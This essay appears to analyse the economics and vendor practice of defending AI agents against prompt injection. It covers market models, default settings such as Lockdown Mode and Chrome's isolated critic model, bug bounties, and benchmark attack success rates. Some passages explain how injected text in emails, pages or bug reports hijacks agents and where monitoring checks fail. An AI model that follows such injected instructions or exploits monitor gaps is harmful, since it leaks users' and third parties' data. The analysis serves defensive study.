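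Tsoy finds that the competing firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer model lowers a firm's costs, which lets it sell more. Some of those extra sales come from its rivals, so the firm gains more than the industry does. If the firms could agree on a common policy, they would all spend less on safety. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that a one-cent cut in a firm's unit cost is worth 2.3 times as much to the firm as to the industry. If doubling the data also halves preventable accidents, the firm invests about 1.5 times as much in safety as would maximize industry profit.

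More competition doesn't always bring more safety, because each additional firm leaves the others with fewer sales over which to spread an investment, so each may invest less. Nor do firms necessarily protect the public too much. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds consumers' gains from the product to industry profit but leaves out the direct harm consumers suffer from accidents. A firm can invest more in safety than is best for profit and still invest far less than is best for victims.

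The provider has the opposite problem. It doesn't pay for accidents in the basic model, but it can charge more for a safer one, so it has some reason to invest. But the firms keep part of the gain, so the provider may invest too little. Suppose it gets half of the gain from each deal, charges flat subscription fees, and *ρ* is 0.5. As long as the firms also invest, the provider will collect about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. Together, the firms would pay for more, but each one negotiates alone, after the provider has invested.

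Training a model to resist prompt injection is this kind of shared investment. Tsoy's result suggests that providers may do too little of it, despite the large improvements in recent models. The problem should be smaller for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell their own agents and keep the gains from those products. It should also shrink as more firms use the same AI model, because the provider collects a little from each. In Tsoy's model, a provider with enough customers can invest so much that the firms stop investing in safety themselves. An agent vendor that relies on a well-trained model and builds no isolation would be doing much the same. That would be harmful because training and isolation don't give the same protection.

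### When a defense makes the product worse

In Tsoy's model, investing more in safety never makes the AI less useful. The best balance between safety and usefulness is already part of *a*, and more data only helps developers get closer to it. This assumption is fair for some training. Hermon and colleagues, for example, used further training to recover much of the text that a defended model had been discarding.

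Most of the other defenses against prompt injection violate it, because they make the agent less capable or slower to use. If a defense lowers what customers will pay by one cent per task, it hurts the vendor as much as one cent of extra cost. Competition then discourages the defense, because disappointed customers can buy a rival's agent. With the five firms above, a vendor would weigh each cent of lost usefulness 2.3 times as heavily as the industry as a whole would.

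Competition also magnifies a vendor's savings from avoiding accidents, but only for the part of the harm that the vendor pays for. Suppose isolation prevents 9 cents of expected harm per task and makes the agent 3 cents less valuable. A vendor that bears half of the harm gains 1.5 cents per task from isolation, and competition makes it more eager to adopt it. If the vendor bears only a tenth, it loses 2.1 cents, and competition makes it more eager to skip isolation. Tsoy's optimistic result about competing firms therefore applies to injection defenses only when the vendor bears a large share of the harm or the loss of usefulness is very small.

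Tsoy's model also describes ordinary errors, which become predictably rarer as developers add data, but attackers adapt to what developers do. Zorz reports that some training made agents easier to hijack, so more data doesn't always help. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that access to the AI model doesn't let one firm drive the others out of business. That assumption may be optimistic for software companies that now compete on their agents.

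### What rules would do in the two models

None of the minimum standards Tsoy considers reduces safety. A minimum for the firms' products changes nothing if they already exceed it. A higher minimum makes the firms invest more, and the provider doesn't cut back. A minimum for the provider's model raises safety or leaves it the same. Where firms invest in safety themselves, a moderate minimum for the provider's model can also raise the industry's profit, because it gets the provider to make an investment that the firms couldn't arrange separately. Standards that are too strict can make firms give up the technology or drive the provider out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement.

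Fines for accidents also increase investment, though they reduce profits. Subsidies increase both but need public money. Dividing existing liability between the provider and the firms changes neither, because the provider recovers its part through higher fees. New liability gives companies more reason to prevent accidents, but if investment can't prevent most of those accidents, the liability mainly makes the business less profitable and can reduce investment. For prompt injection, much of the loss falls outside the supply chain, on people such as the accounting firm's clients. Making companies in the chain liable for that loss would be new liability, so it could change investment even though dividing existing liability does not.

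*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents an earlier economic model with a less comforting conclusion. A provider builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. They agree on how to divide the revenue, then each invests in turn. Revenue rises with the safety of the final product, while each company's cost rises with the square of its contribution. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

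The table shows what happens if the two companies split the revenue equally in a simple case from the paper, where both have the same costs.

| Rule | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
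| Provider must reach 0.5, specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the provider and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If the provider contributed nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and both would earn less revenue. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the provider can stop investing, because the specialist must supply all the required safety itself to sell anything. The product ends up slightly less safe than with no rule, and the specialist earns almost nothing. A minimum of 0.38 lowers safety more, by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form where the two companies share the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone backfires.

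Rules that bind both companies can work better than no rules. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more. Without rules, each company held back because the other received half of the revenue from its efforts. Both would have liked to promise more, but neither could trust the other to keep its promise. A law makes those promises binding, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

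The two models seem to disagree mainly because the companies negotiate at different times. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on a revenue split before anyone invests, so a provider that does less safety work still gets its full percentage. In Tsoy's model, they agree on a fee after the provider has invested, so a provider that leaves more work to the firms is paid less because its AI model is worth less to them. Tsoy also attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of competition between firms. Real contracts include both arrangements. A large agent vendor can renegotiate or switch to another AI model when a provider neglects safety, while a small one pays the listed price. Weak rules that apply only to small vendors therefore seem the most likely to backfire.

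Neither model captures isolation well. Laufer and colleagues do let safety make performance improvements more expensive. When the two conflict strongly, each company tends to focus on one, and under a rule that covers only the specialist, the provider invests in performance and the specialist in safety. But the specialist can never reduce the performance of the model it receives, whereas a vendor can by adding CaMeL. Laufer and colleagues also assume that customers pay more for a safer product. If buyers can't tell which agents are well defended, companies lose much of that extra revenue, and with it their main reason to invest in safety without a rule.

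### Reputation and repeat business

A vendor that pays no compensation can still lose customers, and this is the strongest reason to expect good defenses without new laws. In the worked example, the vendor adopts the check if each prevented attack would have cost it at least about $3,900. If victims discover a quarter of the attacks and trace them to the agent, each of those attacks would have to cost the vendor at least about $15,600 in lost business.

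A consumer who brings in $10 of margin a month and would have stayed for three years is worth $360. To justify the check, each discovered attack would have to drive away about 43 such customers. One victim quietly cancelling would not be nearly enough, but a widely shared complaint might be. A business customer that brings in $1,000 a month is worth $36,000 over three years, so losing even one would justify the check. Judging by these figures, which are also invented, reputation should protect large companies much better than consumers or small firms. Large customers also have security staff who can trace an attack.

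Switching costs make customers less likely to leave a vendor after an attack. Anderson cites a result from network economics that the value of a company's customer base should equal the total cost of its customers switching to a competitor. A firm that has spent $50,000 connecting an agent to its records won't leave because of an attack that cost it $10,000, unless it expects more of them. Skipping a defense may also be reasonable for a startup that must find customers this year or close, because it has little use for a good reputation in three years and can spend the money on features instead.

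A vendor's incentives depend in part on whether a scandal would also hurt its rivals. If customers blame one product and move to a rival, the careless vendor loses heavily. If they conclude that all agents are dangerous, vendors with better defenses lose sales too, and the careless vendor bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation. Larger companies therefore have a reason to agree on common standards, since they have the most to lose from other vendors' failures.

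A vendor's concern for its reputation gives the least protection to people who aren't its customers. If an agent leaks the tax returns of an accounting firm's clients, those clients have no subscription to cancel. They can leave the firm, which may then leave the vendor, but only if they find out about the leak.

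## What protections do vendors ship, and on what settings?

A vendor can also build a strong defense but leave it off by default, so only customers who turn it on lose some features. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that blocks many of the ways a hijacked model could send private data to an attacker.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans. In June, the company began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, it has these effects:

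- ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so search results may be old or missing.
- Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, stops working. So does deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources.
- ChatGPT may not show images in its answers and can't fetch them from the web.
- ChatGPT can't download files to analyze, although users can still upload their own.
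- Users can't let code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, connect to the network.
- On personal accounts, ChatGPT loses live access to outside services, and it can't make changes in connected apps where that would conflict with the protections. The shopping agent and personal finance features are unavailable too.

Most of these features can make ChatGPT contact an outside server, which a hijacked model could use to leak private data. Lockdown Mode blocks this contact with fixed rules, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing the attack. Willison (2026) praised it for this reason. But the mode is only meant to prevent data theft. Instructions hidden in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer, and data could still leak through an app that stays connected.

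The setting also turns off agent mode, so anyone who wants an agent gives up a lot. Large organizations have more choice, because their administrators decide which apps keep working. OpenAI advises them not to enable any untrusted app, and not to let even a trusted one make changes that an attacker might see. Since a stranger can see a reply to their own email, an assistant at the accounting firm could read the mail but not answer it if the firm followed this advice.

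The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and people with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat. This option makes the setting more convenient, but users will probably turn it off when a task needs the live web, which is also when they are exposed to untrusted pages.

OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode "is not necessary for most users" and lists executives and security teams at prominent organizations among those who might need it. In a post that Willison quotes, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote a little more broadly that the loss of functionality is worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle. An accountant with fifty clients' tax returns would seem to qualify because of that data, and so would the clients, but they can't turn the setting on for the accountant.

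Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. This seems right, because if the protections OpenAI applies to everyone reliably prevented such theft, there would be little reason to offer a mode that disables features an attacker could use.

### Risk labels

OpenAI also introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for certain features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex. For example, a developer who gives Codex internet access sees the label on the settings screen, with an explanation of what changes and when the access is appropriate. OpenAI acknowledges that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of some network features. It thinks users should decide whether to accept those risks, and plans to remove each label once better security makes the feature safe enough for general use.

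The vendor loses almost nothing by adding a warning label, because the feature works as before. The label helps a developer who knows how much damage a stolen password could do and can do without the internet for this task. It helps much less if the developer needs the internet anyway, since they can't tell from "elevated" how likely an attack is or how large the loss might be. After an attack, the vendor can also argue that the customer saw the warning and turned the feature on.

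### What other agents do by default

The table compares four other agents, based mainly on Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Perplexity's *Comet for Enterprise* and OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. The first three agents work in a web browser. OpenClaw is the open-source agent that the altered version of Cline installed without permission.

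| Agent | When a person must approve or take over | Settings for organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Downloading files, entering sensitive data, granting authorizations, opening financial sites | Administrators can limit which sites it opens; off by default for organizations with health-privacy settings |
| Chrome auto browse | Starting a task, sending messages, submitting forms, changing data; the user completes payments and creates accounts | Administrators turn it on and can limit sites |
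| Comet | Logging in, buying things and other sensitive actions | Administrators can disable it or allow actions without confirmation |
| OpenClaw | Nothing, for commands on the owner's machine | The organization has to set up stricter controls itself |

Claude in Chrome can take most other actions without asking. In its newer side panel, which Anthropic is bringing to most paid plans, an automated check reviews the agent's actions by default, much as in Claude Code. The check in Claude Code sees no web pages, but the browser check can see the latest screenshot, which may include an attacker's text, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. This makes the browser check less isolated, though Anthropic may have had little choice, since it is hard to judge a click without seeing what is under the pointer.

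The check also uses part of the customer's usage allowance. Anthropic stopped charging for the equivalent check in Claude Code on most plans, but says automatic approval in the browser uses more of the limit than the other two modes. One of those modes, "Skip all approvals", has no automated check, so a customer close to the limit can get more work out of the agent by choosing a less safe setting.

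Some actions are off limits in every mode, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files. Anthropic also lists "completing instructions from emails or web content" as prohibited. Taken literally, that would rule out tasks that many customers want, such as doing what an accountant asks in an email. A ban on buying things is much easier to enforce, because it applies no matter who gave the instruction.

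Anthropic's advice to users is stricter than its defaults. It strongly advises against using the browser agent to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, open work accounts with sensitive company data or visit sites that contain other people's personal information. Yet it sells the agent to businesses, whose work accounts hold such data. An accounting firm that followed the advice could hardly use the agent for client work. Anthropic also says users "remain responsible" for what Claude does in the browser, which would apply to a firm that ignored the advice and lost client data.

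Google also makes users responsible for what auto browse does, including mistaken purchases, but it asks for their approval much more often. The user first approves a plan, then confirms steps such as sending a message or booking an event. These interruptions may be tolerable because consumers don't use the feature very much; the cheaper of the two subscriptions allows up to 20 tasks a day. A developer whose coding agent runs hundreds of commands would find the same rules exhausting.

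Perplexity says the agent in its Comet browser "always checks" with the user before important or sensitive actions. The Hans India's *Perplexity's Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* gives logins and purchases as examples. But Perplexity's *Managing Comet Assistant Permissions* describes an "Always Allow" option that administrators can enable to let Comet act without confirmation.

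OpenClaw has the loosest defaults of the four. It runs commands on its owner's machine without asking, and the sandbox that would restrict those commands is off by default. Its developers call the lack of approval prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because they assume a single, trusted owner. But trusting the owner doesn't protect against malicious instructions in a web page the agent reads.

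Claude Code also has an optional sandbox. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. A vendor that turned it on for everyone would have to deal with customers whose tools stopped working.

### Stricter settings for some customers

Google sensibly treated reading and acting differently. Gemini in Chrome, which answers questions about the page on the screen, was on by default when Google (2025) announced it for business customers. Google Cloud says that administrators can now turn on auto browse, which can also click and type, for eligible business users. This conflicts with Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, which still lists auto browse as unavailable to anyone whose browser an organization manages.

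Claude in Chrome is off by default for organizations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. After an owner turns it on, it still can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default policy. Even then, the contract in which Anthropic accepts duties for patient data under HIPAA doesn't cover Claude in Chrome.

Anthropic's tests favored auto mode for Claude Code, but according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, organizations with the HIPAA configuration still start in manual mode. If safety were the only consideration, these organizations should have been among the first to switch, so the default evidently depends on more than the test results. Their rules may require a named person to approve certain actions, or Anthropic may be wary of changing a regulated customer's settings.

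Larger customers also get more say in when defaults change. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams about a week after announcing the change, but gave Enterprise administrators more time to review it. In October, it said it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the cheaper plans and would email Enterprise administrators before changing theirs. The people least able to assess a new default are therefore the first to get it, though this may be ordinary account management, since big customers have security staff who might object.

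Anthropic has also tightened a default, so scripts that run Claude Code unattended now start in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise. Since nobody is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless the developer allowed it beforehand. In earlier versions, some of these scripts could start in auto mode, so the change may have stopped some of them from finishing.

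### Isolation in Chrome's agent

Google built some isolation into Chrome's auto browse, so users don't have to find a setting to get it. Parker (2025) says in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that two older ideas, Willison's pair of models and CaMeL, partly inspired the design. Unlike the planners in those designs, Chrome's planning model reads web pages, and Google instead isolates the model that checks the planner's work.

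Suppose the user wants to buy a T-shirt. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The planning model reads the shop's page and proposes an action, such as adding a shirt to the cart.
2. A second model, the "User Alignment Critic", receives a description of the action but none of the raw page content. It decides whether the action serves the user's goal.
3. If the critic rejects the action, the planning model tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.
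4. If the planning model wants to visit a new site, a similar check decides whether the site is relevant to the task.

This reduces usefulness less than CaMeL does because the agent can react to whatever it finds on the page, but it also gives weaker protection. If a malicious review steers the planning model to an overpriced shirt, "add shirt to cart" still looks like what the user asked for. The limit on sites should do more to prevent serious theft. A hijacked shopping agent would have trouble opening the user's email, because the email has nothing to do with shirts.

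Parker describes two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Google began with a simpler version that tracked only the second list, and planned to adjust the rules to "reduce unnecessary friction while improving security". That wording could describe either an improvement or a gradual retreat from strict rules. It would be a retreat if the agent's access grew faster than its resistance to attacks.

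Even the simpler version is evidence against the idea that vendors avoid every defense that limits damage. Google made its agent somewhat less useful to keep it away from unrelated accounts if it is hijacked. Google may have had more to lose than most vendors, though. Parker writes that billions of people trust Chrome to keep them safe by default, and a scandal about the agent could damage the browser too.

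Vendors also keep passwords away from the agent. Google's password manager can sign the agent in without showing it the password, and Anthropic works with 1Password to do the same. This lets the agent finish more tasks and leaves it with fewer secrets to leak. Because the protection also makes the product more useful, even a vendor that cared only about sales would offer it.

### Launching before the problem is solved

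All three large vendors have released agents while admitting that prompt injection remained a risk, but they restricted them to different degrees. Anthropic first offered its browser agent as a limited pilot in 2025. According to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, new safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks in Anthropic's tests from 23.6 to 11.2 percent. The company said it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release, and it blocked the agent from financial sites.

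The agent is now available on every paid plan, though Anthropic still labels it a beta in Chrome. It can open financial sites if the user agrees. Anthropic's models had become much more resistant to prompt injection in the meantime, so looser restrictions may have been reasonable. The delay is useful evidence because it must have cost Anthropic some sales while other companies were releasing browser agents.

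Google published its security design for auto browse in December 2025, about seven weeks before the launch that Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported. But the security company PromptArmor found that the agent in Antigravity, a coding tool Google had released in November, could run commands automatically under default settings, as TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reported.

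Rehberger's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five weaknesses in the new product, including ways for attackers to steal data or run commands by planting text. Researchers had reported such flaws to the makers of Windsurf, a related coding tool, in May 2025. Google began listing the problems publicly only after people started reporting them in Antigravity. Rehberger guesses, as an outsider, that the launch surprised Google's security team.

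The contrast fits Anderson's account of software markets. Antigravity was a newcomer trying to win over developers, who care a lot about speed and convenience, while Chrome already had users and a reputation to protect. But two products can't establish a pattern. Different teams built them, and Google may have assumed that developers could protect themselves better than ordinary Chrome users could.

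### When is a weakness a bug?

Google classed one report about Antigravity as intended behavior, according to an account on Willison's blog. The company also listed data theft and malicious code execution through prompt injection as "known issues". It was working on fixes, but researchers who reported these issues couldn't earn a bug bounty.

Google handled a later report better. CyberScoop describes a flaw that let injected text run code even in Antigravity's Secure Mode, which a cautious user would rely on to prevent this. Pillar Security reported the flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google fixed it 53 days later and paid a bounty.

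Refusing to pay for a known issue is normal, since a bounty is meant to reward new information. The word "intended" matters more, because an agent that runs commands automatically under its default settings is doing what the vendor designed it to do, whereas the agent in Secure Mode did something the vendor had promised users it wouldn't. OpenClaw's documentation similarly calls its lack of prompts intentional. A vendor that promises few limits will therefore have fewer official vulnerabilities, even if its customers are in more danger, so a short list of security bugs doesn't show buyers that a product is safe.

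Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate serious breaches of auto browse's security boundaries. It also runs automated red-teaming, in which software generates malicious test sites designed to derail the agent. Parker says the testing prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as those in social media posts and ads, and those that cause lasting harm, such as credential theft. Google uses the results to check that engineering changes haven't made the agent easier to attack.

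Bounties and red-teaming are real spending on security, but they would make sense even for a vendor that bore little of the harm. In the earlier invented figures, an attack does $10,000 of damage and the vendor bears 6 percent of it, so each prevented attack saves the vendor $600. A $20,000 bounty pays for itself once it prevents 34 attacks, and one vulnerability in a popular browser could easily allow more than that. Bounties and red-teaming also don't restrict the agent's features, so the vendor doesn't have to disappoint any customers. Limits on the sites an agent can visit are better evidence of a vendor's priorities, because they reduce what customers can do.

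### Profit or honest judgment?

OpenAI may leave Lockdown Mode off by default to protect its sales, or because it believes the restrictions would hurt most people more than they would help. The two explanations overlap a good deal, since customers tend to leave when a product stops being useful to them.

OpenAI could be right about its users and the default could still be wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that Lockdown Mode would cost a typical user $20 a month in lost features, but would prevent $15 of expected harm to that user and $10 of harm to other people whose data is in the account. The user is better off leaving it off, and OpenAI can say so in good faith, but everyone together loses $5 a month. Stuckey's statement covers the risk to the person who uses ChatGPT, as is natural for a company thinking about its customers, but leaves out the $10 of harm to other people.

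Auto mode doesn't show whether Anthropic put security or output first either, since the company expected the feature to improve both and never had to choose between them. Anthropic at first kept auto mode off by default in its desktop app, which is some evidence that it cared about security, because a company that cared only about output could have moved faster.

Anthropic's cautious pilot and Google's limits on sites are more informative because both companies gave something up. People can run OpenClaw without paying for a subscription, but its defaults are still looser than those of the commercial products. The incentive to favor convenience evidently remains even without profit from sales. OpenClaw's developers presumably want people to use it, and its users don't want to be interrupted.

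An internal memo showing that a vendor estimated how many attacks a stricter default would prevent, then rejected that default because it would reduce subscriptions, would be strong evidence for the profit explanation. The public evidence from these vendors includes nothing like this. OpenAI's announcement and help page for Lockdown Mode give no estimate of how much harm it prevents or how much useful work it blocks.

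OpenAI could find out by turning the setting on for a random group of users, making it easy to turn off, and comparing them with everyone else. People often keep the default setting, so counting how many left it on wouldn't be enough. OpenAI would also need to count how many tasks they abandoned and how often the restrictions blocked an attempt to send data out. If the group abandoned few tasks, it would be much harder to defend leaving the setting off for people who handle other people's records.

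## Can buyers tell which agents are well defended?

Customers usually know even less than the vendor about how well an agent's default settings protect them. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, explains how hidden quality can ruin a market. Its main example is used cars, because owners know whether their cars are any good and buyers don't. Suppose, using invented figures, that a good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, while a bad car, called a "lemon", is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer. If half the cars are good, a buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most $7,000, and owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once buyers realize that only lemons are for sale, they offer no more than $4,000, so good cars go unsold even though both sides would have gained from a sale.

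Agent vendors choose the quality of what they sell, but the result can be much the same. Suppose a defense costs the vendor $15 a month per customer and saves the customer $30 in expected losses. If customers could recognize the defense, they would pay up to $30 for it, so vendors would build it. If they can't, a vendor that leaves it out can charge the same price and keep the $15. This problem is separate from the externality, because the customer in this example bears the whole loss from an attack. Even customers willing to pay for protection may be unable to find a safer product.

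A well-defended agent can look worse than a poorly defended one, because a two-week trial reveals the slowness and unfinished tasks that defenses can cause but probably no attacks. Longer use may not help either, since a hijacked agent may leave no sign. This can make agents harder to judge than used cars, where a lemon looks like a good car at first but eventually breaks down.

Akerlof argued that sellers of good products can win trust with guarantees and brand names. Guarantees are rare for agents, since few of the AI contracts that Mack examined included even a basic warranty. A brand name helps only if customers hear about it when the seller's agents fail.

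### What vendors publish

Vendors could also solve the problem by publishing good evidence. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on 30 prominent agents for eight kinds of safety information. They found nothing in 135 of 240 cases. Information was missing most often for enterprise agents, at 66 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent for chat products. For 25 of the 30 agents, they found no results from the company's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about outside testing. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, which measure the kind of quality customers can already see.

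Most enterprise vendors documented compliance with general security standards such as SOC 2, which covers how a company controls access to its systems and data. But a company can meet these standards and still sell an agent that a malicious email can hijack. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, hired a firm to try to break into its systems, but published neither the method nor the results.

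Staufer and colleagues didn't test any agents, so a blank entry doesn't mean a defense is missing. Some vendors may share test results privately with large customers. The Index also stops at the end of 2025. It describes Perplexity's Comet as running without approval steps once a task starts, which no longer matches the company's account.

In theory, buyers could treat a vendor's silence as a bad sign if they could compare the results that other vendors published. The vendor with the best results would publish them, the next best would publish to avoid looking average, and eventually only the worst would stay silent. But VentureBeat looked at what four large developers had disclosed by late May 2026 and found no two measures that matched. Anthropic reported success rates for adaptive attacks in four settings. OpenAI gave one score for known attacks on connectors, which link its model to outside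 services. Google gave no rate for Gemini 3, and Meta had tested its filters rather than a product.

The format of a score can also hide large changes. OpenAI's score fell from 0.998 to 0.963 between two models. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2 to 3.7 percent, yet both scores look nearly perfect. Anthropic's browser figure was 31.5 percent before safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. VentureBeat credits Anthropic for publishing both, but a hurried buyer might notice only the 31.5 percent and choose a company that disclosed less. Vendors therefore have a reason to withhold accurate figures that look bad.

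### The comparison that Anthropic paid for

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It had hired a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to attack the versions of both products available on 17 July. Trajectory Labs used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and tried each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have done irreversible harm outside the test, for example by stealing sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

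| | Permission checks off | Automated check on |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models, in Claude Code | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero covers Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Codex's equivalent of auto mode is Auto-review. GPT-5.6 Sol's percentages correspond to 137 and 42 successful attacks out of 720.

This is good evidence that recent Claude models resist these attacks, but almost no evidence about auto mode. If the 0.09 percent average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that had worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. Buyers can't tell from these results which automated check is better, because the two checks faced very different numbers of dangerous actions.

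If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, a model with no recorded successes could still have a true success rate of about 0.4 percent. But ten tries at the same scenario are not independent. If they always gave the same result, the test would amount to only 72 attempts, and the true rate could be as high as 4 percent. The 42 successes against Codex could likewise have come from as few as five scenarios, so a slightly different choice of scenarios might have changed the gap considerably.

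The test also left out the safeguards in the two companies' Chrome extensions, because Trajectory Labs gave both products its own simple browser tool. That may have hurt OpenAI more, since its models did worse on browser tasks. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model rather than every safeguard a customer might have. It also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement, which could change the results.

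Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. This disadvantages Anthropic less than it seems to, because attacks often work less well on a different model. When Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) replayed previously successful attacks in *Adaptive Adversaries*, the attacks worked again in 67 percent of trials on the same model, but in only 12 percent on other models. All the models in the comparison, from both companies, therefore probably faced weaker attacks than a determined criminal would design for them. Anthropic may also have trained its newer models on weaknesses it had found in Opus 4.7, which would help them even on scenarios Anthropic had never seen.

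A paid comparison can mislead buyers even when the testers are honest, because the company paying for it may control which results are published. Anthropic decided whether to publish these results and put them in an announcement promoting its own feature. A company could commission five fair tests and publish only the best one. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, and it disclosed most of the limitations above, but buyers can't check results that a company chose not to publish.

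About three weeks later, Willison (2026) relayed a much less favorable result in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80 percent of the time. In a few cases, auto mode stopped the agent from shutting down the harmful code. Both results can be right, because Trajectory Labs measured an average over 72 scenarios with attacks built for another model, while Rehberger looked for one attack that worked on this product. Rehberger's figure is closer to what matters to a customer, because criminals can keep using whichever attack works best.

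### Why other tests give different answers

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark plants attacks in long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. Attacks succeeded 10.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 33.3 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports Anthropic's claim to be ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Opus 5 is still far from immune. PromptArmor also has a commercial interest in reporting high success rates, and it advertises the benchmark partly on how often its attacks succeed.

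The leaderboard's rankings can also go out of date quickly. Among newer models, the rate was 7.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, each with a margin of error of about 4 points, so neither is clearly ahead of the other. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 2.4 percent.

Tests of complete products can show even worse results. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a July study in which researchers gave malicious bug reports to Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code. Two-thirds of the reports got past every defense, and none of the rejections came from the products' own safeguards. In this test, the user asks the agent to act on a stranger's text, so the agent can't simply ignore it. This figure is therefore more relevant than Trajectory Labs' result to a company that lets an agent handle public bug reports, but it may not be to the accounting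 firm with the inbox assistant.

These tests use different attacks, and a test with a fixed set of attacks becomes easier to pass as developers learn to stop them. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early 2025 post from the US government's center for AI testing, the best existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time against a 2024 Claude model. After testers designed new attacks for that model, the best one succeeded 81 percent of the time. Newer models are much harder to fool, but repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chance of success. Jain and colleagues let an attacking model see each failure and try again. Its success rate was between 0 and 1 percent in the first round, depending on the target, and between 7.9 and 16.8 percent after up to 15 rounds, and it was still rising when the test ended.

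A single average can also hide the weakness that matters most to a particular buyer. Jain and colleagues ran two of their scenarios 60 times on each of three models, and the table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a password secret | 38 | 14 | 12 |
| Ignore a forged change to a review score | 0 | 1 | 47 |

Opus had the lowest overall rate in the 21 scenarios, but a customer who mainly needed an agent to protect passwords would have done better with either of the other two models. Such sharp contrasts may be unusual, since Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios for further testing because the models had differed so much on them.

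A model's score can also differ greatly from that of a product built on it. In a competition that Jain and colleagues organized, 20 teams built defenses around the same small OpenAI model by writing different instructions and processing its inputs and outputs differently. Their systems' attack success rates varied by 26.5 percentage points. A vendor that advertises its model's low attack success rate may therefore be selling a much weaker product. According to VentureBeat, for example, Anthropic's 0.5 percent browser figure applies to Anthropic's own products with all their safeguards, which companies that build on the model through the API don't get.

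Buyers also can't judge how well an agent is defended by its model's general ability. In the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, capable models were only slightly more resistant than weaker ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly capable model, was the easiest to attack.

Press reports can also confuse buyers. According to the headline of Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), only 11 percent of agents "survive" a single hostile document. The assessment behind it scored 100 agents on their exposure to attackers, the damage they could do if hijacked, and their defenses. The 11 percent is the share that had both high exposure and strong defenses. It excludes agents with strong defenses and little exposure, which might be the safest choice.

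### Do vendors compete on resistance?

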